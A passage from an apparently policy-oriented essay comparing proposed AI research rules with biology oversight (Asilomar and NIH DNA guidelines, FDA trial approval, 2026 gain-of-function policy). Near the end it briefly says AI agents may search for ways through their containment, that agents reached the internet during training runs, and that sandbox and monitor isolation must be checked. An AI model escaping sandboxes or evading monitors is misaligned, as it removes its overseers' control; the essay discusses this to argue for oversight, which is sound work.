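An approval rule is closer to *Bernstein*, because an official decides in advance and a developer could argue that training a language model is a step toward producing speech. No court has settled that argument. The rule would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it listed narrow grounds for refusal, set a short deadline and allowed a quick appeal to a judge. It is harder to predict how a court would rule on a ban on publishing a model's weights. People cannot read weights as they read source code, which makes weights look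 more like a tool than speech, but researchers do share them to communicate results.

The broader argument for free inquiry does not defeat either rule, because freedom to investigate a question does not include freedom to endanger other people without their consent. The argument is much stronger against banning a topic altogether.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared they might create a new disease, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They recommended restarting most of the work under precautions that matched the estimated danger.

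The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines had four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. They also called for weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A harmless experiment could go ahead with little delay, while a riskier one needed a more secure laboratory.

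Institutions that do research using recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA with NIH support must follow the current NIH guidelines as a condition of funding. A committee at each institution reviews the work, and at least two of its members must come from outside. According to NIH (2026), institutions must report significant problems and accidents within 30 days. At the two highest containment levels, they must report even a possible exposure immediately. The state AI laws, by contrast, mostly don't require reports of near misses.

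No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA research, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because later experiments suggested that most of the feared dangers were small from the start. NIH relaxed its guidelines several times from 1978 onward as these results came in.

The rules did cause some delay and some odd results. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to make human insulin in bacteria needed a laboratory at the highest containment level, so it flew to a British military site at Porton Down. Its rival Genentech avoided the strictest conditions by building the insulin gene chemically, and announced success first. The Harvard work had moved abroad, as critics of regulation would expect, but to a very secure laboratory.

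Private companies mostly followed the guidelines voluntarily, but in 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, made them binding on everyone in the city. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, though Harvard and MIT probably did more to attract it.

NIH wants to replace the guidelines after nearly 50 years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biohazards, including natural disease agents, while removing unnecessary requirements for low-risk work. An institution would promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve the promise every four years. The comment period closed in October, and the proposal was still pending in late November, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

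### Permission before clinical trials

Before 1962, an American drug company could test a new drug on patients without asking the government. The American partner of thalidomide's makers gave the drug to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave it to patients as an experimental drug, and some of those patients had babies with severe deformities. Congress then tightened the law, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to review trials before they started.

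The law on drug trials applies to private companies as well as universities, whoever funds the research. It is usually simple to tell when the law applies, because the test is whether someone wants to give an unapproved drug to a person. The company sends the FDA its laboratory results and its plan, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A separate ethics committee must also approve the plan, and participants must normally give informed consent.

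Supervision continues after the trial begins. Companies have seven days to report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and FDA inspectors visit some of the sites. Large trials often have a data and safety monitoring board of outside experts who examine the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping the trial. In November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's list, NIH proposed extending risk-based monitoring to all the clinical research it supports and no longer requiring a board for every late-stage or multi-site trial.

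An approved experiment can still be unsafe. In a 2006 London trial that British regulators had approved, researchers gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, about ten minutes apart. All six suffered organ failure but survived. A longer wait after the first dose would probably have protected the other five men, and European guidance later called for one. No controlled study has compared countries that require approval with countries that don't, but few people would return to the system that allowed thalidomide onto the market.

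Approval can also lead to deaths by delaying treatments that work. The length of the delay depends partly on the regulator. In March 2020 the British RECOVERY trial of treatments for Covid-19 enrolled its first patient nine days after its organisers drafted the plan, and within three months it had shown that a cheap steroid saved lives. Reviewers can evidently work quickly when they treat a study as urgent, though they do not treat most studies that way.

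### Gain-of-function research and its changing rules

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the dispute is over experiments that might make a pathogen deadlier or easier to spread. In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers working on the virus then voluntarily stopped for about a year, and that the government proposed new controls in February 2013.

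US policy on risky pathogen research has changed repeatedly since 2012. The government issued oversight policies in 2012 and 2014, paused funding for some virus experiments later in 2014, and lifted the pause in 2017 with a new review system. A May 2024 policy covered more experiments than before but fewer than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). A year later, President Trump ordered a replacement and told agencies to suspend suspect work in the meantime.

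The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026. It forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as a disease agent that spreads more easily, resists treatment or infects new species, and that could cause "significant negative societal consequences". If work might meet this definition, an independent federal body reviews it before an agency can fund it.

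The policy binds scientists and institutions that receive federal money for life sciences. Those institutions must also look for privately funded work of this kind on their premises and report it each year, but the policy only encourages organisations without federal money to comply. Scientists assess their own projects and sign a statement, and a committee at the institution reviews anything doubtful. The federal body may audit up to 25% of the statements that report no danger. After a violation, an institution can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years.

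Whether the policy forbids an experiment depends almost entirely on the second part of the definition, which is whether the result could seriously harm society. For example, to test a vaccine, scientists may adapt a human virus so that it infects mice, which changes the range of species it can infect. Two competent reviewers might disagree about whether the altered virus could cause serious harm. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits for medicine, although the main text bans the research outright.

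The earlier suspensions show that a vague definition can restrict too much research. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards in 2025. Twelve fell under the category for resistance to treatment, though scientists may need resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works. The American Society for Microbiology wrote that the stop-work orders covered some experiments that laboratories had done safely for more than 40 years.

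Scientists disagree about the remedy. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, supported the ban, and also supported case-by-case review of doubtful work because no list could include everything biologists might try. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could be applied in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the country should invest in facilities and training to do the work safely instead of prohibiting it.

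The policy was not yet fully in force at the end of November 2026. One section gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November, and another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects will stay paused until the guidance and the review body are ready. Harvard Medical School still listed them as paused on 24 November, so some had been waiting for more than a year. Nobody can show whether any of these policies has prevented an outbreak, although the delay is easy to document.

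### Where the comparisons fail for AI

NIH can make scientists follow its rules because it funds their research. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so threatening to withdraw a federal research grant would hardly affect OpenAI. The clinical trial system is a better model because it binds companies by law. The biology policies also don't cover privately funded research, and the 2026 policy acknowledges that closing this gap would take further legislation.

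Results also spread more easily in AI. Someone who reads the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus still needs a laboratory and usually has to buy DNA. The government can regulate that purchase, and by July 2027 NIH will require the researchers it funds to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. A stolen or published AI model is ready to use. Running it takes far fewer chips than training it did, so controls are much weaker once the model is out. Precautions before and during the research therefore matter more in AI than in most of biology.

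Biologists could reduce danger by using weakened bacteria, but a developer cannot weaken a model when testing its full abilities. An AI agent may also search for a way through the barriers around it, whereas a virus spreads only if someone or something lets it out. The barriers around an AI test therefore have to improve as models do, while a sealed biology laboratory can keep the same walls for decades.

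Rules in biology change slowly. The government plans to review its gain-of-function policy at least every four years. On that schedule, an AI rule written when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 might not have been reviewed until November 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face. An AI regulator would need the power to update the technical details of its rules within months, and developers would need a way to challenge bad updates.

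Clinical trials also differ from AI tests in that most of the danger falls on volunteers who were told about it and agreed. Hugging Face had no such choice. That strengthens the argument for overseeing AI tests, but it removes one of the protections that make clinical trials acceptable.

### Which objections defeat which rule

The two sample rules have different weaknesses.

| Objection | Isolation for dangerous tests | Approval before a large training run |
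|---|---|---|
| Regulators know too little | Minor, since inspectors can check for barriers and monitors | Defeats any version in which officials must predict what the model will do |
| Research is hard to define and observe | Moderate, since developers can relabel or hide a test | Minor, since large runs are easy to count |
| Burden on safety research and small groups | Moderate, but exemptions and shared facilities would help | Minor for small groups, which cannot afford such runs |
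| Work moves abroad or into secrecy | Minor, since compliance is cheap compared with moving | Serious if approval is slow and rivals don't need it |
| Free inquiry and speech | Minor, since publication stays free | Unsettled, and worse if officials have wide discretion |

None of the objections is a good enough reason to abandon the isolation rule, but legislators should write it differently because the research it covers is hard to define. The experience with gain-of-function research is a warning against a trigger based on vague future consequences. The rules for recombinant DNA are a better example, with several levels of containment and a quick route for harmless work. The strictest level might apply to frontier agents that have hacking tools and no safeguards, and the mildest to a small model that can only produce text.

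Someone would also have to check the isolation before a dangerous test began, because Anthropic's incorrectly configured evaluations show that a written promise is not enough. But better isolation might make developers bolder. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging faster deployment of immature systems. A developer that trusted its sandbox might remove more safeguards or test more agents at once. The rule would still be worthwhile if inspectors tried to break the barriers instead of accepting the developer's assurance.

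The approval rule fails if officials have to decide, before training starts, whether a model will be dangerous. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, and results from its predecessor are only a rough guide. An FDA reviewer, by contrast, can examine animal studies of the drug that people will take.

A narrower version avoids much of this problem. The developer would describe its security, its monitors and the results that would make it stop the run, and could begin after 30 days unless the authority found a specific safeguard missing. It could apply while still preparing, so most of the wait need not delay the run. Officials would have to understand security and monitoring, which is demanding but possible. A court could review a refusal more easily if it was based on a missing safeguard rather than a prediction.

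Even this version might come too early, because a model has few ways to affect the outside world during pre-training. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet during later runs in which they had tools. A second check before reinforcement learning with tools would come nearer the time when accidents are likely, and by then there would be a model to test. If legislators could require only one check, they would probably prevent more accidents by putting it there than at the start of training, as long as good security for the weights was already compulsory.
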